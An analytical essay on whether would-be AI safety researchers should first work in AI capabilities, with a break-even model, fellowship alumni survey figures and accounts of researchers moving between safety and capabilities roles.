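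The most developed argument for this plan is that one more researcher adds little to capabilities work, which already receives billions of dollars. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more would add only 1/6,000. Meanwhile, a person who worries about AI risk learns a part of machine learning that may later prove important for safety, as interpretability did. She may also become prominent enough to influence her colleagues and employer. The adviser who made this argument believes that safety researchers do much of their good through such influence rather than through their own research.

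The 1/6,000 figure is only a rough guide to the harm, because it counts everyone at a general machine learning conference. If about 2,000 people worldwide can advance large language models, someone who joins that group increases its size by 1/2,000. People also contribute unequally. Another adviser pointed out that individual top researchers account for large amounts of progress, though a newcomer probably contributes less than the average.

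Several advisers therefore limited their support to junior people. One wished AI companies would slow down, but thought someone early in her career should probably take a technical job at one if it suited her better than the alternatives, because the skills she gained would probably do more good than her work did harm. This adviser also suggested asking about the safety team first, and warned against jobs such as fundraising, which speed up a company without teaching much useful for safety work. Another told students to choose the project that would teach them most and not to worry, because few student projects end up mattering.

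Some safety researchers give doctoral students a stricter version of this advice. They say a student should choose her early projects for what they teach her, and start judging projects by their effects once she knows enough to make a real contribution. She should not claim that the early projects contribute to safety. If she does, she may persuade herself that ordinary capabilities work is relevant to safety, and a company full of people who have done that would look more careful than it is.

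Engineering skills learned in capabilities work are useful in safety work. According to *AGI safety career advice*, the best alignment research, with few exceptions, engages heavily with neural networks, and even theoretically minded people should learn to code well enough to work with models. But frontier laboratories test for strong engineering skills before hiring, so anyone they hire already has many of the skills she would go there to learn. She would gain more in contacts and standing than in skills. These would help her most if she stayed at the same company, since laboratories tend to fill product safety jobs with their own engineers.

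### Speeding up the technology

The main objection is that capabilities work makes the danger arrive sooner. One adviser considered this effect so large that it outweighed any benefit from learning about the field or influencing colleagues. The adviser imagined a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study, or 10 years with it, in a world that survives only five years after such AI arrives. If progress is steady, researchers can do half the work in those five years, and they need ten years beforehand for the other half. If capabilities work brings human-level AI forward by a year, they lose one of those ten years.

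How much a job speeds up AI progress depends on the work. 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) says that training ever larger models probably contributes most. Fine-tuning and building applications contribute less, although good products attract investment that pays for larger models. One of the anonymous advisers made a similar distinction and advised against work on the main bottlenecks, such as making the training of large models more efficient, unless it had a clear safety benefit or careful safeguards. The adviser did not consider a career benefit a good enough reason. This advice rules out some of the most prestigious capabilities jobs but allows most academic machine learning.

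Faster progress might also reduce some risks, because fewer companies might be building human-level AI when it arrives, and computing power would have less time to accumulate and cause a sudden jump later. The adviser who made the point about fewer companies also observed that faster progress leaves concerned people less time to rise to positions of influence. A researcher who follows the plan and speeds up AI therefore leaves herself less time to benefit from the reputation she is building.

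80,000 Hours gives little weight to the common argument that if a researcher turns down a capabilities job, someone equally good and less worried will take it. A job offer is evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that companies are short of talent. The argument also fits badly with the plan, which depends on her doing well enough to stand out.

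### Losing the original aim

Another objection is that she may never leave. One of the advisers who favoured capabilities jobs for junior people noticed that employees of these companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that this was largely due to wishful thinking and conformity. Another adviser could imagine someone joining OpenAI to learn, making friends there, and becoming convinced that the risk is overblown without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. This adviser supported taking such a job to build skills only if the researcher kept friends who worry about AI and continued to read about the risks.

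Money can have the same effect. 80,000 Hours reports that pay at frontier companies is high enough to stop some people from leaving when they think they should, and often rewards staying for the first few years. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Governments and independent evaluators might distrust a former employee, especially one who still owns shares in the company. Her years there could therefore improve her reputation with some safety employers and damage it with others.

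In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes how he prepared for these pressures. He is a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He intended to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably even if his Anthropic shares lost value. He also agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there. But he had already published his main views on AI risk, and a new graduate could hardly negotiate such terms or be as sure of her views before joining.

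Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recommends writing down in advance what would make you leave a company and sharing it with friends who will hold you to it. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he also says that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years. This is a problem for anyone hoping to change a company from inside, but less so for someone who went there to learn and planned to leave anyway. The plan is more likely to fail for people who stop disagreeing with the mission, since they may stay.

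Some of them may be right to change their minds. Carlsmith did not want to rule out in advance learning something that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views. Social pressure also affects people who go straight into safety. Agarwalla (2023) warned in *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers* that money and other incentives unrelated to the strength of the arguments were drawing effective altruists into AI safety. Todd also sees the opposite temptation, since it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is a well-paid one at a famous company.

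### Whether safety jobs excuse further scaling

The plan often ends with a job on a laboratory's safety team, and some critics think this also does harm. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell their products. Managers can also move safety researchers onto commercial projects. If Ellen is right, a researcher who completes the plan at a frontier laboratory is still helping the company build more powerful models.

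Others reply that somebody has to do safety work at the companies building the models. Todd finds the idea of leading companies without any worried staff "pretty scary". Carlsmith thinks companies are unusually well placed to show others how to test for danger and to share credible evidence of it. He considers Anthropic beneficial on balance, though he is not certain. He would not rule out working for a harmful company if his own work there did good. He published some of his disagreements with Anthropic to avoid suggesting that he endorsed everything it did.

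80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs at frontier AI companies. Its earlier review, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed as an advantage that "many" roles had a high potential to reduce risks, which the updated review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, changes to "some". Koehler (2024), presenting the update, attributes the revision partly to events that had made the organisation more concerned. In the year before the update, OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, and several senior safety staff resigned. Both versions rank frontier companies among the best places to build career capital in AI.

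### When the investment pays

A simple calculation shows what the plan needs in order to work. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a researcher has H years left in which her work can affect the outcome. If she goes into safety now, she does one unit of useful work a year, or H units in total. If she first spends k years in capabilities, she later does m units a year in safety, but only with probability q, the chance that she actually moves. Investing does more good on average if

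q·m·(H−k) > H

With H = 10, k = 3 and m = 2, the left side is 14q, so q must exceed 0.71. The table shows the lowest sufficient q for other values, still with three years in capabilities:

| Years left (H) | Productivity × 1.5 | Productivity × 2 | Productivity × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never pays | Never pays | 0.83 |
| 8 | Never pays | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

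If her productivity doubles, no value of q is enough when H is below 6, and at exactly 6 she breaks even only if she is certain to move. A larger H lowers the q she needs, but q must always exceed 1/m. For someone who expects to double her productivity, the plan is therefore worthwhile only if she is more likely than not to move, however many years she has.

The longer she stays in capabilities work, the less likely she is to move to safety. If she has a 10% chance each year of giving up the plan, q, the probability that she still moves, is 0.73 after three years, barely above the 0.71 she needs. After four years it is 0.66, and the plan is then worthwhile only if the extra year has raised m from 2 to more than 2.5.

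The comparison also has to include how she would have developed in safety work. Fellowships, non-profits and government institutes now offer much of the training and many of the contacts that once made a capabilities job attractive. This lowers m, even if the capabilities job is as good as before.

Todd uses a similar calculation to defend building skills generally. He says that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in about four or five years, so it is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. By the formula above, it takes five years after the training year, or six in total. With only five years in total, a researcher would do 4.8 units of work instead of 5, but she would do more than 5 if she kept up even a quarter of her usual work while training.

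The harm done by capabilities work can be added as h, the harm from one year of it measured in units of safety work. If she never moves, the harm continues for all H years. Investing then pays if

q·m·(H−k) > H + h·k + (1−q)·h·(H−k)

which simplifies to

q > H(1+h) / ((m+h)(H−k))

In the main example, a harm (h) of 0.1 raises the necessary q from 0.71 to 0.75, and a harm of 0.5 raises it to 0.86. One of the anonymous advisers opposed to capabilities work claimed that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because she helps one and stops helping the other. This implies an h of 1, which requires a q of 0.95. If h is above 1.33, the plan fails even if she is certain to move. People who think that a worried employee does more good than harm would make h negative. At an h of −0.2, the necessary q is just over 0.63.

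### Disagreements about facts and ethics

Much of the dispute is about the values of H, m, q and h, which are questions of fact. H depends on forecasts. Todd recommends planning over five to ten years. In the main example, the plan cannot work if H is five years, and it needs a q of 0.71 if H is ten. H may extend past the arrival of human-level AI, since there may be useful work to do afterwards. But 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* now tells employees of frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon", and a researcher who agrees should use a low H.

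Based on Hill and colleagues' study of topic changes, a modest move within computer science might reduce the chance of a highly cited paper by about an eighth. If her useful work fell by the same fraction and never recovered, m would drop from 2 to 1.75 and the necessary q would rise to 0.82. However, citations are a poor measure of useful safety work, and the study did not test whether time in capabilities makes people better at safety work.

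To measure q, someone would have to follow people who took capabilities jobs intending to leave. The anonymous advisers describe what they have seen or would expect but don't give a rate, and Todd's 20% is a rule of thumb. Publicly known moves into safety show that the switch is possible, but people who abandon the plan rarely announce it.

Facts alone cannot settle h, because two people could agree on how much a job speeds up AI and still disagree about whether a later benefit can justify the harm. 80,000 Hours is wary of justifying harm this way because people can use the argument to excuse unethical actions, but it considers a complete ban too dogmatic. One adviser did rule out, on any ethical theory, publishing capabilities advances or making the industry look more exciting and profitable. Someone who treats this as a firm rule would reject such work even if q were 1.

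Even that adviser did not object to a job at an AI company that keeps its research private and stays away from the frontier. 80,000 Hours also suggests learning machine learning at companies that build products without speeding up the development of much more powerful AI. A researcher could gain many of the same skills there with little risk of causing harm, but she would have a less famous employer on her résumé and fewer contacts at the frontier laboratories.

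## What safety fellows do afterwards

Nobody has measured how many people who start in capabilities work later move to safety, although the plan of starting there depends on that number. Better figures exist for people who start in safety, because fellowship programmes and one independent reviewer have tried to find out where alumni went. All of them found that most alumni were still working in safety. Their estimates of the share working in capabilities range from about 1% to about 10%, depending on who answered and how jobs were classified.

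### What MATS offers and whom it admits

MATS had trained 446 people by early 2026. Its summer 2026 programme offered 12 weeks with a mentor in Berkeley, in London or online, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing power, and housing, meals and travel. The mentors come from frontier laboratories, government institutes and non-profits. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so many spend about a year in safety research before they need a job.

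Getting into MATS has become much harder. In summer 2022, the first time anyone could apply, it accepted 33% of applicants. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. These rates come from the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a forum post by one of the people who run MATS.

According to a web analysis of MATS data, about 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. A language model removed the clearly unsuitable applicants and scored the rest. About 600 went forward, and mentors then ranked the people who had applied to them. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. The analysis reads like an internal working document, and its figures are provisional until MATS confirms them.

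For experimental research, the score weighted research skills at 50%, technical skills at 35% and soft skills at 15%. It then multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' projects, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant from a distant field with otherwise perfect marks would therefore score 0.8 instead of 1. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty for changing topic, but this one applies before the applicant has started.

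In practice, applicants also need some tangible research output, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS co-founder Ryan Kidd. Fellows are thus a small group who had already begun to build a record, and their later careers may differ a lot from those of other people who try safety work.

Recent fellows may also differ from early ones. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic argued that MATS now attracts people who want prestigious, highly paid machine learning jobs, and that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. The post's author thought the second claim was wrong. He agreed that more mentors now care mainly about whether a fellow can carry out research, and said that fellows' coding scores and ratings from mentors had risen. If the critic is even partly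 right, recent fellows have less reason to stay in safety work than early ones did, and surveys of early fellows will underestimate how many recent ones leave.

### The 2024 survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and received 72 replies (a 46% response rate). MATS reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment. This figure combines the 49% who were working or interning on alignment or on control (ways of keeping an AI system in check even if it is misaligned) with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. One respondent (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

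The remaining fifth were doing something else. One was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on unrelated topics but still thought about alignment in their spare time. Most people who had left alignment work had therefore not gone into capabilities.

MATS originally reported 7% in capabilities work, or five people. Two of them had finished the programme too late to belong in the survey. The correction lists the other three, two of whom first replied in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics. Excluding these four people reduced the published figure by four-fifths. Including the two late respondents would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because several other alumni also replied late.

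The missing replies matter more. A response rate of 46% means that MATS surveyed about 157 people and that about 85 did not answer. Someone who has gone to build more capable models may be less keen to fill in a form from a safety programme. If p is the share of respondents in capabilities work, r is the response rate, and non-respondents are k times as likely as respondents to be in capabilities work, then

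overall share = p × (r + (1 − r) × k)

| How much likelier non-respondents are to be in capabilities work | Overall share, from 1 in 72 | Overall share, from 3 in 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 3 times | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| 10 times | 8.2% | 23% |

With a factor of ten, about 12 of the 85 non-respondents would be in capabilities work, for a total of 13 out of 157. The last column starts from a figure that is probably too high, but it shows how much two replies can change the result. Nobody knows the true factor, and it could be below one if people with demanding safety jobs were less likely to have time to answer.

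The 78% figure is just as sensitive to non-response. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research since starting the programme, but the most common kind was a LessWrong post (45%). Safety employers read LessWrong, while a university committee or a product team would probably give such a post little credit. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them in job applications, 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned career capital that employers could easily recognise.

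A fellow's new reputation may therefore be worth more inside safety work than outside it, which gives her a reason to stay even if her convictions weaken. A couple of alumni also described drawbacks to leaving their previous work. One had slightly strained the relationship with a doctoral supervisor by leaving for a while to do unrelated work. Another, a former machine learning engineer, thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in the old job.

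### Later counts

Another MATS report followed participants in its spring 2024 extension. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. Another 6% were building skills in industry outside safety, and 17% had no job as of December 2024. Most had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. If the laboratories were not hiring fellows in that period, few could have moved to frontier capabilities work, so the low figure from 2024 may partly reflect a lack of offers.

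In the advertisement for its ninth programme, MATS stated that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them were at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS did not explain there how it classified people.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The web analysis mentioned above covers 106 of them, split into nine cohorts of between 4 and 20 people, and it has serious problems. Adding up its table gives about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier laboratories, so most people must appear in both columns. Yet the written summary puts 50% to 80% or more at safety non-profits and safety companies. The summary also states that alumni credited skills less often than connections and a stronger résumé, whereas in the table, skills come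 first:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |

About a third of the 106 belonged to the eighth cohort, which probably ran that same summer, so they would hardly have had time to leave. MATS warns in the analysis that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and treats its results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. The analysis has no category for capabilities work.

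A 2026 forum comment, apparently by someone at MATS, gives a much higher estimate of moves to capabilities. It puts the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs among alumni at eight to one, which would mean 10% work in capabilities if 80% work in safety. The 2024 survey implies a ratio of 56 to one, so it cannot be the source. The commenter cites "longitudinal" career data but gives no counts, dates or definitions. The data may come from a separate project that MATS described in 2024, when it was looking up where each alumnus worked because the survey was incomplete. Such a search would include people who ignore surveys, which could explain the much lower ratio.

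In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked beyond MATS, going through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. His preliminary results suggest that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety. He produced that figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and told a reader that he had no formal definition of working in the field. His search would also miss people who don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who now work on something else have less reason to mention it.

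About 30% of the people in this count attended GovAI, Talos or IAPS, which Clay groups with governance. Most of them were not choosing between kinds of machine learning research, so the 80% is weaker evidence about researchers than the sample size suggests.

Clay found that 139 people (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship, and that 72 (11.1%) had done another after the one he was studying. The share who did a later fellowship was 6.9% among MATS alumni and 20.2% among alumni of ERA, another research fellowship. A second fellowship keeps someone in the field for a few more months without giving her a permanent job. One reader thought this was reasonable, since some people need six months to change careers and others need three. But a count taken during a second fellowship would include the fellow as retained even if she later failed to find work.

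Asked how many fellows had gone to frontier laboratories outside the safety teams, Clay estimated 4.5%, or about 30 people.

| Count | People | In safety | In capabilities | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 | 78% | 1.4% | More than half did not reply |
| Same survey, with non-respondents ten times as likely to be in capabilities | About 157 | 36% to 90% | About 8% | The factor of ten is an assumption |
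| Forum comment, 2026 | Not given | About 80%, from MATS's other figures | About 10% | No counts or definitions |
| Clay | 647 | About 80% | 4.5% in non-safety jobs at frontier laboratories | Quick judgements from LinkedIn |

Clay's 4.5% could be too high or too low as an estimate of capabilities work. It may include people in policy or operations, and it leaves out anyone who builds more capable models at a smaller company.

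### When the employer is a frontier laboratory

The share of alumni "still in the field" depends on which jobs at frontier laboratories are counted. Suppose that out of 100 alumni, 50 work at non-profits and government institutes, 25 on safety teams at frontier laboratories, 5 in other jobs at those laboratories, and 20 elsewhere. Counting any job at a laboratory with a safety programme gives a retention rate of 80%, while counting only the safety teams there gives 75%. A critic such as Ellen, who thinks that safety researchers help laboratories to scale, might count only the alumni at non-profits and government institutes, which gives 50%.

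Even people's own descriptions of their work can be ambiguous. Kidd writes in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that alumni on laboratories' safety teams generally described their work in the 2024 survey as alignment or control, but some also ticked capabilities. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and follow ordinary ones more reliably could accurately tick both alignment and capabilities.

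A count by team also misses fellows whose work shifts from safety to capabilities while their job titles stay the same. It can miss the opposite shift too, when someone hired to train large models ends up testing them for dangerous abilities.

Start-ups raise the same problem. According to MATS, around 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety companies. The critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* expects many young founders to end up building training environments, which are simulated tasks that laboratories buy to train their models. The post's author knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and that more such companies would follow.

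### Why few fellows seem to move back

MATS selects people who are unlikely to leave safety work for better pay. It cut its stipend from $50 to $40 an hour before summer 2023 and to $30 for the following winter, after 85% of surveyed alumni said they would accept that amount. It did so partly to afford more fellows, but Kidd also thinks low pay is a good way to select people, because accepting it is a costly signal of commitment. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come without a stipend. A low rate of return to capabilities work among such people is therefore weak evidence of what an average machine learning graduate would do after two years on a safety team.

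Many fellows would also have been in the field anyway. When MATS asked the 63 people in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% a job at a technology company outside alignment. For the first group, staying in safety continued an earlier plan. The second group would tell us more about whether fellows move back, because they had ordinary technology jobs to return to, but MATS has not reported their later careers separately.

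The alumni also answered the surveys early. Members of the summer 2023 programme responded within about a year of finishing it, and the figures for the extension cover only five months. If 3% of the alumni still in safety work moved to capabilities each year and stayed there, only 3% would have moved by the time of a one-year survey, but the share would rise to 14% after five years and 26% after ten. Choi's transport researchers, many of whom went back to their old topics, had publishing careers of at least ten years.

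Fellows can leave safety work without moving to capabilities, and exhaustion is one reason. Kidd writes that training a researcher takes a long time and that many drop out. One respondent to the MATS survey called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. 29% of respondents were working independently, so many alumni faced these pressures even though the survey counted them as successes.

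Julian Hazell and Spencer Greenberg have discussed a recent survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Of the respondents, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. We can't infer rates for safety fellows from these figures, because people with problems may have been more likely to respond and the survey covers much more than AI safety. The figures do suggest that wanting to leave is far more common than moving to capabilities work.

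Burnout can also look like a career decision. A fellow worn out by grant applications might take a steady job at a technology company and end up making its models faster. Her employment record would look the same as that of someone who left for higher pay or a more prestigious field. Reputation may still have played a part, because a stronger one would have made it easier for her to get a secure job in safety.

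### A study that would settle the rate

A better study would look up the jobs of everyone who finished a fellowship in a given period, whether or not they answered a survey. It could build on MATS's own search for its alumni's employers. The researchers would record when each job began and ended, and what the person did before the fellowship. Without knowing what people did before, they could not distinguish a former capabilities engineer who returned to that work from a physics graduate who entered it for the first time.

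Two people would then independently classify each job by what the work involved, without knowing which fellowship the jobholder had attended. They would use papers, job descriptions and short interviews, and the interviews would matter most at laboratories that keep research confidential. They would need a category for mixed work and should publish how often they disagreed. The study should follow people for at least five years and separately report moves to capabilities work, other technology jobs, unrelated research and unemployment.

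The study would also need a comparison group to show whether the fellowship keeps people in safety. Many rejected applicants are very capable, and Kidd thinks the best option for many of them is a doctorate or an ordinary technology job. Applicants on the waiting list would make the fairest comparison, since mentors ranked them just below those admitted. Kidd has also discussed choosing fellows partly at random, with results after 6 to 18 months. Random choice would remove the differences between the groups, but 18 months is too short to observe most moves back.

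The study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% share in capabilities work from a 10% share, at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly four cohorts of 120 fellows, plus as many people from the waiting lists. Measuring the share for fellows alone is much easier. With complete records for 446 alumni and a share of 10%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

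The dates of the moves would be as useful as their number, because they would show whether moves back come in clusters, as the herding models predict. Departures caused by exhaustion or expiring grants should be spread more evenly over time.

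## Researchers who moved publicly between safety and capabilities

Publicly known moves come with dates and explanations, which the counts of fellows mostly lack, but they are a biased sample. Journalists report a move when the person is famous, accuses an employer of something or joins a rival, and most early-career researchers' moves meet none of these conditions. Alberto writes in *The Singularity Paradox* that news coverage favours people who go from one AI company to another over people who leave the industry. These cases can therefore show that a kind of move happens and how people explain it, but not how often it happens.

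Researchers' stated reasons don't prove their motives either. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned in 2024 over disagreements about how the company handled safety research. But in his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He may have been polite, or NDTV may have inferred his motive from the departures around him. People who leave a company often want to stay friends with former colleagues, and those who want to change the company have a reason to sound harsh.

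### From capabilities to safety

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, then turned his own research towards safety. He said ChatGPT had persuaded him that human-level AI could arrive much sooner than he had assumed, and that he feared for his children and grandson. He went on to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI with no goals of its own. Bengio already had a permanent post and one of the strongest citation records in science, so the move posed little risk to his career.

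John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, is the clearest public case of a researcher who moved to safety work and then back to capabilities. He had worked mainly on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. In August 2024 he moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He left about six months later, saying only that he found another opportunity compelling, and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

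The closest early-career example is Jacob Coxon, who was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. He said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports that he had worked on building frontier models and found it strange how much of the programming he now left to AI.

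Coxon left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest, according to NDTV. Giving up those shares is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he wrote. But he went from building models to warning the public about them, which isn't the same as taking up safety research.

### From safety to capabilities

The research organisation Epoch AI measures and forecasts trends in AI and gets much of its funding from donors who worry about the technology's risks. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, and his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated office tasks for training and testing AI agents. Mechanize's stated aim is to automate all work. Besiroglu said full automation could bring explosive economic growth and much higher living standards.

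Some people in the safety community complained that Epoch's research had turned out to be preparation for capabilities work. Others were impressed, and the investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. It is debatable whether this was a move out of safety. Forecasting is as useful to people who want to build the technology as to people who want to prevent harm, and a forecaster who never shared the donors' fears would not have reversed their position.

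Researchers can also move between safety and capabilities work without changing jobs. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing frontier AI at all three leading companies. He worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, so he saw some of this himself.

Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Their engineering work was mostly training models with human feedback, which Richard Ngo thinks a far-sighted capabilities researcher would also have chosen. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team before he co-founded Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to build much larger language models, partly because he thought alignment research needed them. John Schulman presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the web,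 as an alignment project because a model that can look things up may be more honest. Much of WebGPT's code reportedly went into ChatGPT.

Few people at DeepMind took large language models seriously until Irving arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 he started work on Gopher, the company's first, and then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper described building a general chatbot as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd because the researchers had to create the capable system before they could align it.

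Ngo attributes these choices partly to self-deception. He says arguments about the indirect effects of research are so flexible that people can justify whatever brings them money, prestige and closeness to power. He admits that such attractions were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Few people in these cases name prestige as a motive, and his account of his own motives is more reliable than his guesses about other people's.

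Some of those guesses are disputed. Christiano told Ngo that he had opposed scaling up GPT-2, and has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo cites the headline result from Ouyang and colleagues in reply. However, they compared a small model trained on both examples and human feedback with the original GPT-3, which was trained on neither, so the result doesn't settle how much the human feedback added. Ngo also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on the effects of scaling.

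Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI, replied to Ngo. He accepts that alignment research has often made AI more commercially valuable and so sped up its development. He considers this almost inevitable, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment problems. But he thinks Ngo too readily assumes that the benefits were close to zero. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, they write out much of their reasoning in words people can monitor, and they can help with safety research. Marks credits safety work with some of this, and thinks each improvement makes the next generation of models easier to manage.

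Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck. Another commenter, Raemon, argues that a company will eventually fix any fault that hurts its sales, so safety researchers gain little by fixing it early and should work on problems that companies would ignore. This is a good objection to assigning scarce safety researchers to product faults, though it is weaker if a fault could do serious harm before the company fixes it.

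Nobody has measured how much this work benefited safety or how much it accelerated AI. Settling the question would require knowing how AI would have developed if these researchers had done something else. Irving seems to have been torn. He later joined Britain's AI Security Institute, and wrote that he thought the safety benefits of such work often outweighed the acceleration, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

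### From OpenAI's safety teams to Anthropic's

Leike kept the same topic when he changed employers. He had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, and the two announced their departures within hours of each other in May 2024. Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*, a blog entry that reprints a news report, quotes posts in which he said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities and his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month to lead a team with a similar purpose.

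In January 2026, Andrea Vallone also joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Leike. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team and worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5. In her last year there, she led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of mental illness.

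Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risks, moved in the opposite direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI, according to Alberto. None of the three left safety work, so they would all count as having stayed in a survey like MATS's. Their moves show that a safety researcher who disagrees with one laboratory can continue her career at another, which was much harder when few laboratories had safety teams.

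### Out of the laboratories

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team from early 2025 until February 2026. He had studied why chatbots flatter users and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to ABC Money's *The AI Safety Expert Who Leaked OpenAI’s Darkest Internal Report* (2026). He wrote in a letter to colleagues that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes. He planned to pursue poetry, return to Britain and spend time out of public view.

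Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week and explained why in The New York Times. She objected to OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, whose users tell it about their illnesses and relationships. According to WSFL's *AI safety shake-up*, she feared that advertising would give the company a reason to influence users in ways that nobody yet understands. Newspapers often grouped the two resignations together, although her complaint about a business model was much more specific than his about values in general.

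Miles Brundage left on better terms. He had advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for human-level AI, and he resigned in October 2024 as the company disbanded his team. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* reports that he expected to have more influence outside the company, wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done what he came to do. He also wanted to publish more freely, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. OpenAI offered to support his new work on AI policy.

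Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company around the beginning of September 2026. On 1 December he published an open letter to his former colleagues, which is described in IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. He left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic made the world better. He thinks the company keeps building stronger models because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, and that this gives its staff a reason to think the worst of competitors. He wants the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, to talk more.

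Zarkesh also wrote that he had once compared the company's culture to a hive mind, and that he now thinks he was prejudiced against Altman. He says talking to hundreds of people in AI and the media since leaving has made him surer of his decision. This is consistent with colleagues shaping each other's opinions, but someone who has given up a good job also has a reason to conclude he was right.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

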